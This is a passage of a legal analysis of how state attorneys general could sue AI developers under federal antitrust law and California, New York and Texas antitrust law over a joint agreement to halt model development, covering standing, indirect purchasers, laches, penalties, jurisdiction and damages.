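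### The statute of 1976

Congress gave attorneys general the power California had wanted, in provisions that now run from section 15c to section 15h of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. A suit under them would proceed as follows:

1. The attorney general sues in the state's name on behalf of "natural persons residing in such State". Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies. The claim must be for injury to their property caused by a violation of the Sherman Act, and the state must file within four years after the claim arises.
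2. The attorney general publishes a notice of the suit. The judge can require further notice if publication alone would be unfair to someone.
3. Residents who want no part in the money claim can opt out by filing a notice with the court. The result binds those who stay in, so they can't bring their own federal damages claim if the state loses.
4. The state can't drop or settle the case without the judge's approval, and residents must receive notice of any proposed settlement.
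5. If the state wins, the judge subtracts anything that belongs to a business or to a resident who opted out, and anything that duplicates an earlier award for the same injury. The state then receives three times the remaining damage, plus its costs and a reasonable lawyers' fee.
6. The judge decides how to distribute the money. It can go to residents or into the state's general funds as a civil penalty, but residents must have a reasonable opportunity to claim their share.

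An attorney general who sues in bad faith may have to pay the defendants' legal fees. Section 15d provides a simpler way to estimate residents' total losses, but only for agreements to fix prices, so a state suing over a halt may not be able to use it.

The deduction for duplicate awards matters because of *Buist*. If the four subscribers got a nationwide class certified and won damages for a joint halt, a state that sued later could not collect again for the same residents and months. The statute still allows both cases to be filed, however, and a state might prefer to bring its own in case the class action failed on a ground that didn't apply to the state.

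In a crime law passed the same year, Congress also offered state antitrust offices up to $10 million a year. According to *Old, Not Odd*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, the programme supported work in 45 states, and 25 of them used the grants to set up their first antitrust unit. Enforcement of state antitrust statutes had been "virtually dead" by 1961.

### Buyers further down the chain

Less than a year after the 1976 law passed, the Supreme Court reduced the number of residents the law could help. The State of Illinois and 700 local governments had accused the makers of concrete block of fixing prices. The makers sold block to masonry contractors, who sold their work to general contractors, who sold finished buildings to the governments. In *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), the Court held that, as a rule, only the direct purchaser can recover federal damages for an overcharge,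 so the masonry contractors could sue for those damages but the governments could not.

The rule follows from an earlier decision that a direct purchaser may recover the whole overcharge even if it passed the cost on to its own customers. If later buyers could sue too, the manufacturer might pay for the same overcharge twice. The justices in *Illinois Brick* also doubted that courts could work out how much of an overcharge each layer of sellers had passed on.

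A U.S. Senate committee objected that the rule left most consumers without a remedy, because they usually buy from shops and other middlemen. It called that result "flatly contrary" to what Congress intended in its antitrust laws, including the 1976 act. The committee proposed a bill to reverse the decision, but Congress never enacted it.

Kansas and Missouri later tested whether a state could avoid the rule by suing for its residents. A pipeline company and several gas producers had allegedly conspired to raise the price of natural gas, which utilities bought and supplied to homes. According to a Justice Department brief, the two states sued on behalf of residential consumers, while the utilities brought their own claims.

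The states lost by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kansas v. UtiliCorp United Inc.* (1990). The majority held that only the utility had a claim, even though it had passed the overcharge on to its customers. Because the 1976 statute let attorneys general bring only claims that their residents already had, the states could not sue on those customers' behalf. The states had a sympathetic case, since regulators controlled the utilities' prices and the pass-on was easier to trace than in most industries. The Court still refused to make an exception, which suggests that it would not readily make one for software.

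The bar applies to federal damages. Many states' own antitrust laws let indirect purchasers recover, which is one reason an attorney general would add state claims to the complaint.

### Six users in the example halt

Under these rules, people who lose the same improvement can be in very different legal positions. The table assumes a state has already proved that Form B is illegal.

| Who is affected | Can the state recover federal damages for them under section 15c? | Is there another federal route to damages? |
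|---|---|---|
| A resident who subscribes directly | Yes, if the state proves a loss | The resident's own suit or a class action |
| A resident who uses the model through another company's product | Probably not | That company can sue for its own loss |
| A free user | Probably not | None that is well established |
| A local business | No | Its own suit, if it bought directly |
| A private hospital awaiting a better model | No | Its own suit, if it was already a direct customer |
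| A state agency that buys licences | No | The state's proprietary claim, if it bought directly |

The direct subscriber fits the statute best, but the state still has to identify an injury to property. If the price hasn't changed, the state would have to rely on the loss of value that the *Buist* plaintiffs allege. The state does have one advantage over a private class. Many online services require customers to arbitrate disputes individually, but a state hasn't agreed to those terms, so it has a good argument that they don't bind it.

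How the subscriber pays may matter too. In *Apple v. Pepper* (2019), the Supreme Court held that iPhone owners who buy apps through Apple's store are Apple's direct customers, which helped consumers who wanted to sue Apple. An AI developer might use the same reasoning to argue that a person who subscribes through an app store is the store's direct customer and only an indirect customer of the developer. A state would reply that the subscriber has an account and a contract with the developer. The state would be wise to build its case around people who pay on the developer's own website.

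A resident who pays for a language-tutoring app built on one of the halted models is in the same position as the gas customers in Kansas, because the resident buys from the tutoring company, which buys access to the model. A state could argue that the gas case differs because a halt creates no overcharge to trace. It could add that the tutoring company's lost sales and the resident's worse lessons are separate losses, so a court could compensate both without paying anyone twice. This argument is reasonable, but a court would still have to separate the effect of the missing model from the tutoring company's own choices about price and quality. Judges adopted the direct-purchaser rule to avoid this kind of inquiry.

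The tutoring company could sue on its own behalf, but it may not want to sue the developer that supplies its main input.

Many users pay nothing, so their claim for damages is weak. A state might argue that they give the developer their data and attention in exchange for the service, and that the developer uses these to improve its products or sell advertising. The state would then have to show that the halt made this exchange worse for users and put a dollar value on the difference. The states' 2020 suit against Facebook, whose users also paid nothing, avoided this difficulty because the states asked for an injunction instead of damages.

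Local businesses fall outside section 15c, even if they are small and can't afford to sue. This rule is hard to apply to people who work for themselves, because section 15g doesn't count a sole proprietorship as a natural person. If a freelance illustrator pays $20 a month and uses the model for both client work and personal projects, part of the loss arguably belongs to a business. If many subscribers use their accounts this way, the state will need a method for separating household from commercial use before it can present a total.

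A private hospital is excluded for the same reason, whether or not it makes a profit. Even the hospital's own claim would be speculative if it had never bought the current model and was only waiting for a better one, because it would have to show that it would have bought the new model and what it would have gained. Patients might lose more than the hospital if, for example, the delayed model would have caught tumours that doctors missed. The state couldn't recover antitrust damages for those patients, because their injuries are physical and the statute compensates injuries to property. But the harm to their health would help the state establish a quasi-sovereign interest when it asks for an injunction.

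A state agency isn't a natural person either, but the state can sue as a customer over what its agencies buy. The Supreme Court held this in *Georgia v. Evans* (1942), a case about asphalt Georgia had bought for its roads. But governments often buy software through resellers, and the state could then lose for the same reason Illinois did, because it isn't the direct purchaser. Some states guard against this with contracts that transfer the reseller's antitrust claims to the state, and an attorney general would want to check the AI contracts for such a clause.

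These distinctions would matter little if the state wanted only to end the halt. Section 16 of the Clayton Act allows injunctions against threatened "loss or damage" and doesn't require an injury to business or property. An order letting each developer resume work would help the subscriber, the tutoring customer and the hospital. A state could also seek the order in its own right as a customer. In the Hawaii case, the parties practically agreed that the capacity in which a state sued made little difference when it sought an injunction.

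### When a state waits too long

A state that asks for an injunction must act reasonably promptly. In December 2020, 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam sued to make Facebook, now Meta, sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. Facebook raised the defence of laches, under which a judge can reject a claim if the plaintiff delayed unreasonably and the delay harmed the defendant.

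In *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), the states answered that laches doesn't apply to sovereign governments, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed. The judges reasoned that the states were suing under section 16 as a "person" and had to accept the limits that apply to any other person. They treated the suit as a private action even though almost every state had joined it. They used the four-year limit on damages claims as a guide to how long a delay was too long, and found that the delay had harmed Facebook because it had spent years combining the businesses.

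*Old, Not Odd* criticises this reasoning for giving too little weight to the states' long history as public enforcers. It points out that the trial judge in the same case thought the presence of states could matter. A New York judge later cited that remark in a suit by Texas and other states against Google and declined to apply laches at such an early stage. The federal government doesn't face this problem, because defendants can't use laches against it.

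A six-month halt leaves little room for this defence. An attorney general who sued in the second month would plainly be in time. If the attorney general waited until the seventh, the halt would already be over, and the judge would want evidence that the companies were likely to do it again. The state would still have almost all of the four-year period to seek damages for its residents.

Delay could matter more under an open-ended scheme such as OpenAI's proposed moving limits. If developers published a shared ceiling and a state did nothing for six years, the developers would say they had planned research, hiring and data centres around it. The state would respond that stopping a continuing agreement is easier than splitting up a merged company. The D.C. Circuit gave that argument some support when it explained that the four-year guide suits challenges to acquisitions particularly well, because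 undoing an acquisition late is so disruptive. The court rejected the states' separate complaint about Facebook's rules for outside app developers without deciding whether laches also barred it.

### Who decides what protects residents

An attorney general who sues to end a joint halt claims to be protecting the state's residents. The governor, the legislature or federal safety officials may believe that the halt protects those residents. A state's quasi-sovereign interest covers its residents' health as well as their finances, so both sides can appeal to it.

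The developers might therefore argue that the state has no standing, because its residents are safer with the halt than without it. A court would probably not weigh that benefit when deciding standing. Standing depends on whether the state has alleged a real injury to its residents, and the loss of better products is an injury even if greater safety makes up for it. Justice Brennan, writing for four justices in the apple case, said a state is entitled to "decide which concerns of its citizens warrant its protection and intervention", and he thought federal judges should not second-guess that decision.

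The majority's legislative test gives the developers a slightly better argument. If a state had passed a law encouraging AI companies to pause together, its attorney general would have trouble arguing that the state would use its lawmaking power to prevent such pauses. But the majority offered that test as one helpful indication, not a requirement. A general AI safety law would help the developers even less, because a legislature can want safer models and still object to four companies deciding among themselves when to release them.

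A state doesn't lose its standing because the federal government disagrees with it. A state can't sue the federal government as parens patriae to shield residents from federal law, because the United States represents them in that relationship. But a state can sue private companies, even when federal officials approve of their conduct. In 2019 a group of states sued to block the merger of the phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint, and they continued after the Justice Department agreed to a settlement that allowed it. The states lost after a full hearing.

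In 1943 the chairman of the War Production Board issued a certificate approving joint rate-setting by the railroads in the Georgia case. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the certificate didn't block Georgia's suit, partly because it authorised neither coercion nor discrimination against a region. A federal official's praise for a joint halt would carry less weight than that certificate. A formal exemption could defeat the state's claim by making the halt lawful, but the state would still be a proper plaintiff.

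Disagreement within a state is harder to resolve, because state law determines who represents the state in court. An elected attorney general can often sue without the governor's consent. A legislature can limit that power, and section 15h also lets it pass a law making the federal damages procedure unavailable in its state. Residents who approve of the halt can opt out of the damages claim, but they can't opt out of an injunction that ends the halt for everyone.

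## State antitrust statutes, with California's Cartwright Act as the main case

If four AI developers agree to halt development and a tutoring app stops improving as a result, the app's users cannot recover damages under federal antitrust law, but they might under California or New York law. A state's courts have final authority over what its own antitrust statute means, so an attorney general can lose under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and still win under state law over the same agreement.

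In *California v. ARC America Corp.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that federal antitrust law does not preempt state statutes that let indirect purchasers recover damages. Several states had bought cement, partly through middlemen, from producers accused of a nationwide price-fixing conspiracy, and they sought damages under such statutes. A federal appeals court had thought the statutes would weaken direct purchasers' incentive to sue and otherwise undermine the goals of *Illinois Brick*, the decision that limits federal damages to direct purchasers.

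The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Nobody claimed that Congress had expressly displaced state antitrust law or taken over the whole field, and the justices found no conflict between state and federal rules. *Illinois Brick* had interpreted a federal statute, so it didn't settle what a state may put in its own. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae supporting Appellants* had supported the states, arguing that Congress never meant to interfere with their broad authority over antitrust.

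The dispute was about who could recover, but the same reasoning applies to what counts as a violation. A state may prohibit an agreement that Section 1 allows, unless its law conflicts with a federal statute or violates the Constitution.

### What the Cartwright Act forbids

California's statute matters most for a joint halt because Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco and Google is nearby in Mountain View. The legislature passed the Cartwright Act in 1907 and left it largely unchanged for more than a century, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025). The act prohibits "trusts". Section 16720, reproduced in Public.Law's *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 16720*, says that a trust exists when two or more persons combine their capital, skill or acts for one of several listed purposes. Three of those purposes could describe Form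 B, the signed agreement:

- to create or carry out "restrictions in trade or commerce"
- to "limit or reduce the production" of merchandise or any commodity, or to raise its price
- to prevent competition in making or selling merchandise or any commodity

The ban on limiting production seems the closest match, but it covers only merchandise and commodities, and a chatbot subscription may be neither. The developers would say that they sell a service and that the 1907 legislature had physical goods in mind. A state could avoid that argument by relying on the ban on "restrictions in trade or commerce", which isn't limited to merchandise and commodities.

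California's courts have applied the act to services for decades. In *People v. Building Maintenance Contractors' Association* (1953), the California Supreme Court had no doubt that a price agreement among maintenance contractors was a trust. In 1978, the court heard a case about an alleged combination to restrict trade in publishing legal notices. In *Cianci v. Superior Court* (1985), it abandoned an older exception for the professions and applied the act to doctors. Given these cases, the act probably covers software too.

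Section 16722 voids any agreement that violates the act. If the agreement to halt was illegal, a developer that signed Form B could later resume training, and the other three could not enforce its promise in a California court.

### Who can sue in California

Under section 16760, the attorney general can sue as parens patriae for people who live in California and recover three times their losses. The procedure closely resembles the federal one and also excludes businesses, but California lets indirect purchasers recover. Business Law Today's *California’s Antitrust Regulations Go Beyond Federal Protections* explains that the state changed its law in 1978, the year after *Illinois Brick*, to cover any injured person "regardless of whether such injured person dealt directly or indirectly with the defendant."

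This gives the tutoring customer a claim in principle, and an attorney general could include that customer's loss in the total. Proving the amount would be no easier than in federal court.

District attorneys, the elected prosecutors of California's 58 counties, can also bring civil suits under the act. Paul Weiss' *Proposed California Legislation Would Increase Antitrust Penalties* lists injunctions and damages among the remedies available to these public enforcers. Even if the developers persuaded the attorney general that their halt was wise, a district attorney who disagreed could still sue, although the state constitution gives the attorney general supervisory power over district attorneys.

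Local businesses and other private plaintiffs can also sue. The California Law Revision Commission (2026), a state body that recommends changes to legislation, notes that California courts decide who has standing by testing for proximate cause, a sufficiently direct link between violation and loss. The federal test of antitrust injury is narrower. The commission also notes that California courts have accepted cases against companies with smaller market shares than federal courts usually require. That could help a state if the developers persuaded a court that the market includes older and freely downloadable models.

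### In re Cipro and federal precedent

Federal decisions influence how California's courts read the Cartwright Act, but they don't bind them. In *State ex rel. Van de Kamp v. Texaco* (1988), the California Supreme Court found that California had modelled the act on the statutes of other states. Courts had previously assumed that it copied the Sherman Act. An article for the State Bar of California pointed out that the decision in theory freed state judges from increasingly conservative federal precedent.

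The main modern authority is *In re Cipro Cases I & II* (2015). Bayer held the patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Barr, a smaller drug company, challenged the patent so that it could sell a cheaper version. Bayer paid Barr almost $400 million to drop the challenge and stay out of the market until the patent expired. Buyers sued under the Cartwright Act. The California Supreme Court held that such a settlement could be illegal if the payment exceeded the cost of litigation plus the value of anything else Barr had provided, because the excess would suggest that Bayer was paying Barr to delay competing.

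The Cartwright Act is worded in absolute terms, but the court in *Cipro* acknowledged that "not every agreement within the four corners of its prohibitions has been deemed illegal," in a passage quoted by the research service Alexi. A plaintiff must usually show an anticompetitive purpose or effect, and the steps after that are similar to those of the federal rule of reason.

The developers would point out that nobody paid anyone under Form B. A state would reply that each developer received something valuable, its rivals' promise not to overtake it. It would add that Bayer at least had a patent, which lawfully keeps competitors out for a time, while the four developers have no right to keep one another's models off the market.

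California courts don't have to follow federal antitrust precedent, which in theory could help either side. A state judge could give safety more weight than the U.S. Supreme Court did in the engineers' case, where it refused to consider whether competition was dangerous. Section 16725 also permits agreements whose purpose and effect is to promote competition or that are "in furtherance of trade". But the maintenance contractors argued in 1953 that they had acted in furtherance of trade, and the court still called their agreement a trust. The justifications in *Cipro* are benefits to competition, as in federal law. No California decision is known to have upheld an agreement among rivals to withhold a product because it might be dangerous.

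### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

Two amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. The first, AB 325, makes complaints harder to dismiss. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025), a complaint need only allege facts showing that an agreement "is plausible", not facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action." Lawmakers were mainly worried about companies that set prices with the same software, but the rule covers every claim under the Cartwright Act. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, describe it as a new, lower pleading standard.

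The change would help a state most with Form A, the separate announcements. Suppose four developers halt in the same week after a serious accident. A federal judge applying *Twombly* could dismiss the case if independent reactions to the accident seemed just as likely as an agreement. In California, the complaint doesn't have to rule out independent reactions.

If its complaint survives a motion to dismiss, the state gets access to the companies' files, but it still has to find evidence of an agreement there. AB 325 deals only with complaints and doesn't address the evidence needed to reach trial. In *Aguilar v. Atlantic Richfield* (2001), a case about gasoline prices, the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs evidence at that stage that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently.

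Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) raises the question of whether AB 325's lower pleading standard will apply in federal court. It probably won't, since federal courts generally follow their own rules on what a complaint must contain. An attorney general who wanted the benefit of AB 325 would therefore file in a California court and leave out the federal claims. The developers would struggle to move such a case to federal court. In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state's suit on behalf of its residents isn't a "mass action" that defendants can move there.

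AB 325 also restricts "common pricing algorithms", which it defines broadly enough to create legal risk for some safety plans. The definition includes any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or a "commercial term", such as availability, output or level of service. OpenAI's proposal would set a shared, moving limit on capability. If each company reported its scores and a formula then determined which models they could all release, the formula would arguably fit the definition even though it would not set prices.

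Using such a formula is illegal only if it is part of an unlawful agreement or if one party coerces another into adopting the recommended term. The statute doesn't define coercion. An auditor who published a recommendation would probably be safe, but one who threatened to cut off computing power from any company that ignored it would face a real legal risk.

The other amendment, SB 763, raised the penalties. GovBuddy's *SB 763* (2025) gives the text:

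- The maximum criminal fine for a corporation rose from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss from the violation if that is greater.
- The maximum criminal fine for an individual rose from $250,000 to $1 million, with the same alternative.
- The attorney general or a district attorney can now recover a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 763 originally proposed longer prison terms too, but the final text kept the maximum at three years. In setting the civil penalty, a judge or jury considers factors such as the seriousness, persistence and willfulness of the misconduct, the defendant's net worth and its cooperation with the investigation. Developers that had announced their halt openly and handed over their records could ask for a low penalty. The state would answer that a company that deliberately signs an agreement has acted willfully. The penalty is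 added to any damages, because the bill makes the remedies cumulative.

Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Approves Higher Penalties Under California Antitrust Law* (2025) reported that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supported the increase, arguing that the old penalties were too low to deter companies. Mondaq's *California Antitrust Law Changes Underscore State’s Intent to Maximize Deterrence* adds that his senior antitrust official has talked since 2024 about resuming criminal cases after 25 years without any. An openly announced safety agreement would be an odd choice for the first new case, because a secret price-fixing ring is much easier to explain to a jury.

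The Cartwright Act's criminal section covers the executives who sign a halt agreement, as well as anyone who "aids or advises" in the violation or knowingly "furnishes any information to assist" in carrying it out. Outside evaluators who test the models and tell each company when to stop would want their own legal advice before taking the job.

### The COMPETE Act

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a third amendment, AB 1776, known as the COMPETE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until then the Cartwright Act covers only conduct by two or more businesses. Morrison Foerster's *California Redefines “Monopolization”* (2026) explains that the new provision will also forbid a single company from monopolising a market, and that only the attorney general and district attorneys can enforce it. They must prove "substantial market power", which the act does not define.

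The new provision would be hard to use against a developer that halts separately, because stopping training doesn't keep anyone else out of the market and lets rivals gain ground. The state senate removed a proposed ban on unilateral restraints of trade from the bill, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Enacts COMPETE Act* (2026). With that ban in place, an attorney general might have argued that even a developer acting alone had restrained trade by holding back a finished model.

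The new provision also covers companies that conspire to monopolise. It could apply if the four developers tried to stop outsiders from catching up during the halt, for example by persuading chip suppliers not to sell to them.

For Form B, the act's guidance to judges may matter more than its ban on monopolies. It calls the Cartwright Act "broader in range and deeper in reach" than the Sherman Act, a phrase from *Cianci*, and describes federal decisions as "at most instructive". According to CalMatters' *AB 1776* (2026), courts must also read California's antitrust laws liberally, in the way that best promotes free and fair competition. A judge unsure about a joint halt would have some reason to decide for the state.

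An earlier version of the act provided that benefits in one market couldn't offset anticompetitive effects in another, and at one stage that benefits to some people couldn't offset harm to others. Either rule would have made it hard for developers to defend a halt on safety grounds by pointing to the bystanders it protected. The legislature dropped both rules. Hovenkamp (2026), in *What is in California's "Compete Act"?*, calls the final act a vast improvement on earlier drafts.

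Supporters of tougher enforcement were less happy. The American Economic Liberties Project complained in *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* that too much now depends on the discretion of one elected official and on the governor's budget. That budget has grown, and Paul Weiss' *Proposed Expansion of California’s Cartwright Act Passes Senate* (2026) puts the state's antitrust funding at about $14.3 million. Newsom urged caution in his signing message, quoted in Wolffe's *Newsom just signed California’s anti-monopoly bill. Big business watered it down* (2026), saying he expected judges and prosecutors to "penalize clear wrongdoing, without creating needless uncertainty."

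### California's Unfair Competition Law

California also has an Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Violating another statute counts as an unlawful practice, so proof that a halt violated the Cartwright Act would normally also establish a violation of this law. The civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, but a court may count violations by the number of customers affected, so the total could be large.

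The word "unfair" in California's Unfair Competition Law might cover conduct that falls just short of an illegal agreement. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court said that in disputes between competitors the word covers conduct that threatens an early-stage antitrust violation or offends the policy of the antitrust laws. An attorney general who couldn't prove an agreement might argue that the developers' public exchange of promises fits that description. But in *Chavez v. Whirlpool* (2001), a state appeals court held that conduct antitrust law permits as reasonable can't be unfair for the same reasons. If the developers made their decisions separately, the Unfair Competition Law probably wouldn't help the state much.

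California's Unfair Competition Law lets more officials sue than the Cartwright Act does. The city attorneys of San Francisco and the state's largest cities can seek penalties under it. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the district attorney of Orange County had accused drug companies of agreeing to delay a cheaper cholesterol drug. The California Supreme Court held that the district attorney could seek penalties for violations statewide. A suit over a joint halt in AI development would also allege a delay, and one county's district attorney could seek penalties covering subscribers throughout California.

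### New York and Texas

New York's Donnelly Act covers agreements that restrain competition in any business "or in the furnishing of any service", so it avoids California's problem with the word "commodity". The Texas Free Enterprise and Antitrust Act of 1983 copies the language of Section 1 and also covers services. The three states differ more in their remedies and in how they treat federal decisions.

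| | California | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to federal precedent | Instructive but not binding | Courts generally follow it unless state policy, wording or history justifies a difference | The statute tells courts to read it in harmony with federal decisions |
| Damages for indirect purchasers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation, plus up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law | Up to $1 million for a company and $100,000 for an individual | Civil fines, with a higher limit for corporations |
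| Powers to investigate before suing | Subpoenas for documents and testimony | Subpoenas for documents and testimony | Civil investigative demands for documents, written answers and testimony |
| Criminal exposure | Up to three years in prison; fines of up to $6 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, or twice the gain or loss | Up to four years in prison; fines of up to $1 million for a company and $100,000 for an individual | Up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $5,000 |

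New York's highest court explained its approach to federal law in *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), a dispute over the state attorney general's demand for brewers' documents about their exclusive sales territories. The brewers argued that such territories were lawful, but the court let the investigation go ahead. An attorney general doesn't have to show a violation before asking for evidence, only a reasonable basis for the inquiry and a link between the inquiry and the documents. Developers would therefore find it difficult to resist a subpoena about a halt by arguing that the halt was legal.

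A suit by the state matters more to New York consumers than the wording of the Donnelly Act suggests. Hovenkamp notes that private parties file about 90 per cent of the actions under the act. But in *Sperry v. Crompton* (2007), the state's highest court barred consumers from bringing class actions under it in New York's courts, because treble damages count as a penalty. Without a class action, few subscribers would hire a lawyer over losing a few dollars a month.

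Texas law is the least favorable of the three to consumers. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Segura* (1995), parents who had bought infant formula from shops accused its makers of fixing prices. The Texas Supreme Court held that they couldn't avoid the bar on suits by indirect purchasers by suing under the state's consumer protection law. Texas also trebles damages only when the violation was "willful or flagrant". A state suing over a signed agreement should be able to prove willfulness, but the developers could argue they acted openly, on legal advice and for the public's safety.

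The link to federal law makes it easier to predict how courts in Texas would treat a safety defence. Texas judges would start from the engineers' case, so the defence would face the same obstacles as in federal court. An attorney general who wanted a court to go further than federal law would have a better chance in California.

### An agreement made in San Francisco

Suppose the four developers sign Form B in San Francisco and the Texas attorney general sues in Austin. The developers could object that the Texas court has no power over them, that the Texas statute doesn't reach the agreement, and that the Constitution forbids Texas from regulating it.

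The weakest objection is that the court lacks personal jurisdiction. A court has jurisdiction over an out-of-state company if the company deliberately does business in the state and the lawsuit relates to that business. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court let accident victims sue Ford in their home states because Ford had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in those states, even though it had first sold the cars in the accidents elsewhere. AI developers sell subscriptions to Texans and depend on Texas for computing power. OpenAI, for example, uses a very large data centre in Abilene.

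The state would also cite *State v. Volkswagen* (2023), in which the Texas Supreme Court allowed Texas to sue German carmakers over software updates that changed the emissions controls of cars in the state. The companies designed the software in Germany but controlled its delivery to Texas vehicles. A developer could argue that a halt is different because it consists of sending nothing to Texas. That argument would probably fail, since the claim would be about subscriptions the company continued to sell there.

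Texas courts have jurisdiction over a developer only if that developer has its own connection with the state. In *National Industrial Sand Association v. Gibson* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court refused to base jurisdiction on the effects of a conspiracy alone. This might protect a foundation or foreign laboratory that had joined the halt and sold nothing in Texas, but it wouldn't protect a company with a million Texan subscribers.

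The statute's purpose is to promote competition in trade "occurring wholly or partly within the State of Texas". A promise signed in California should be covered if it lowers the quality of a product sold in Dallas. But in *Coca-Cola v. Harmar Bottling* (2006), the Texas Supreme Court limited relief for harm outside the state. Rival bottlers had sued over Coca-Cola's deals with shops in Texas and three neighbouring states, and a narrow majority refused relief for the out-of-state harm because nobody had shown that it would help competition or consumers in Texas. The Texas attorney general could therefore seek money for Texans' losses but not for Oklahomans'.

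An injunction is harder to confine to one state. A developer could release a finished model only in Texas by checking where its customers live, but it can't limit training that way, so an order to stop honouring the training ban would in practice end the halt for everyone.

The developers would argue that this is unconstitutional. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and the U.S. Supreme Court has long read it to prevent states from discriminating against or unduly burdening that trade. Companies used to argue that the clause also made state laws almost automatically invalid if their practical effect was to control business outside the state.

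The Court rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa and elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The justices upheld the dismissal of the producers' suit, reasoning that many ordinary state laws affect behaviour beyond the state's borders. They would not strike down a law for that reason when it treated local and outside producers alike. The Texas statute also treats everyone alike, and it would apply to an agreement that affects sales in Texas, much as California's law applied to pork sold in California.

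*Ross* leaves the developers some arguments. The Court distinguished an older case about a state law that governed transactions with no connection to the state, so Texas would have to base its case on Texan subscribers. Most of the justices also kept a test that weighs a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits, and four of them thought the pork producers had alleged enough of a burden for their case to proceed. The developers could likewise argue that a nationwide order issued to benefit one state's subscribers burdens interstate trade too heavily.

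An older line of cases about sport may be more useful to developers. In *Partee v. San Diego Chargers* (1983), a football player sued under the Cartwright Act over National Football League rules. The California Supreme Court held that the act couldn't apply because the league needed one set of rules for teams in many states. Developers could argue that a halt also needs to be national to work. But each developer can train a model alone, while football teams need one another to produce a game. The wish for a single national rule also comes from the agreement the state is challenging.

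California's antitrust law may reach further than Texas's if the developers met in California. In *AT&T Mobility v. AU Optronics* (2013), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution allows Cartwright Act claims over goods bought in other states if enough of the conspiracy took place in California. But the tutoring customer in Houston, who can't recover under Texas law, is unlikely to be able to use California's more generous rule. In *Stromberg v. Qualcomm* (2021), the same court set aside a nationwide class of phone buyers who had sued under California law. Some of the buyers lived in states that bar claims by indirect purchasers, and the judges thought those states' choice should be respected.

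## What a state could win: damages, penalties and court orders

A state that proves a joint halt was illegal could ask for damages, civil penalties or a court order. To win damages, it would have to put a value on AI models that nobody built or released, which may be harder than proving the agreement. Civil penalties avoid that problem because they don't depend on anyone's loss. A court order could end the agreement quickly, but it probably couldn't make a developer train or release a model.

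### Antitrust injury

A plaintiff can lose money because of an antitrust violation and still recover nothing. The rule comes from a dispute over bowling centres. Brunswick, a large maker of bowling equipment, took over some centres that couldn't pay for equipment they had bought on credit, and kept them open. A company that owned competing centres sued, arguing that the takeovers broke merger law. It wanted the profits it would have made if the failing centres had closed, and a jury awarded nearly $2.4 million before trebling.

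The Supreme Court held in *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (Marshall, 1977) that the company couldn't recover that money, because its complaint was really that competitors had survived. A plaintiff must show antitrust injury, which is a loss of the kind antitrust law exists to prevent and which results from whatever makes the conduct illegal. Since 1986 the Court has required private plaintiffs who want only an injunction to show a threat of such injury.

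Subscribers whose models stop improving fit this definition well, because they lose what competition would have given them. Others hurt by the halt might not fit it. For example, if the four developers used the money they saved to cut prices, and a smaller company outside the agreement lost customers as a result, that company would be complaining about cheaper competition, much like the owner of the bowling centres.

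The best precedent for the subscribers is *Glen Holly Entertainment v. Tektronix* (2003). A business that rented out film-editing equipment alleged that Tektronix had agreed with its main competitor, Avid, to discontinue an editing system. The federal appeals court for the western states held that losing the product was an antitrust injury to the customer. But customers had already used the Tektronix system, and an AI model that nobody has released is harder to treat as a loss.

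Courts have disagreed about how far to go in imagining technology that was never developed. In *Kloth v. Microsoft* (2006), computer buyers claimed that Microsoft had deprived them of better software. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because judges would have had to "create in hindsight a technological universe that never came into existence".

A more recent ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2026), helps the state. The judge let users of Google's free search engine pursue a claim that Google's exclusive contracts had held back better alternatives. The users said competition would have produced search engines with more privacy, fewer advertisements or payments to users for searching. The judge found this plausible because small versions of these benefits already existed.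 For example, DuckDuckGo offered more privacy, and Microsoft's Bing gave users rewards worth up to 25 cents a day.

A state would therefore want evidence that the missing model was already being developed, even if it was only partly trained. If nobody had started work on it, the claim would look more like the one in *Kloth*.

### What subscribers lost

The *Buist* plaintiffs call the lost value of their subscriptions a "quality-adjusted overcharge", arguing that the companies sell access to their most capable models and to a stream of improvements. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that no effect on products has appeared yet, because development takes months.

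The developers would say that subscribers got the model they paid for and could cancel at any time, but antitrust damages depend on what competition would have delivered, whether or not anyone promised it. The state would still need to estimate the loss in dollars. Its economist could survey subscribers about what they would pay for various improvements, or compare the prices that businesses pay for older and newer models. Either method requires an assumption about how good the model would have been without the halt.

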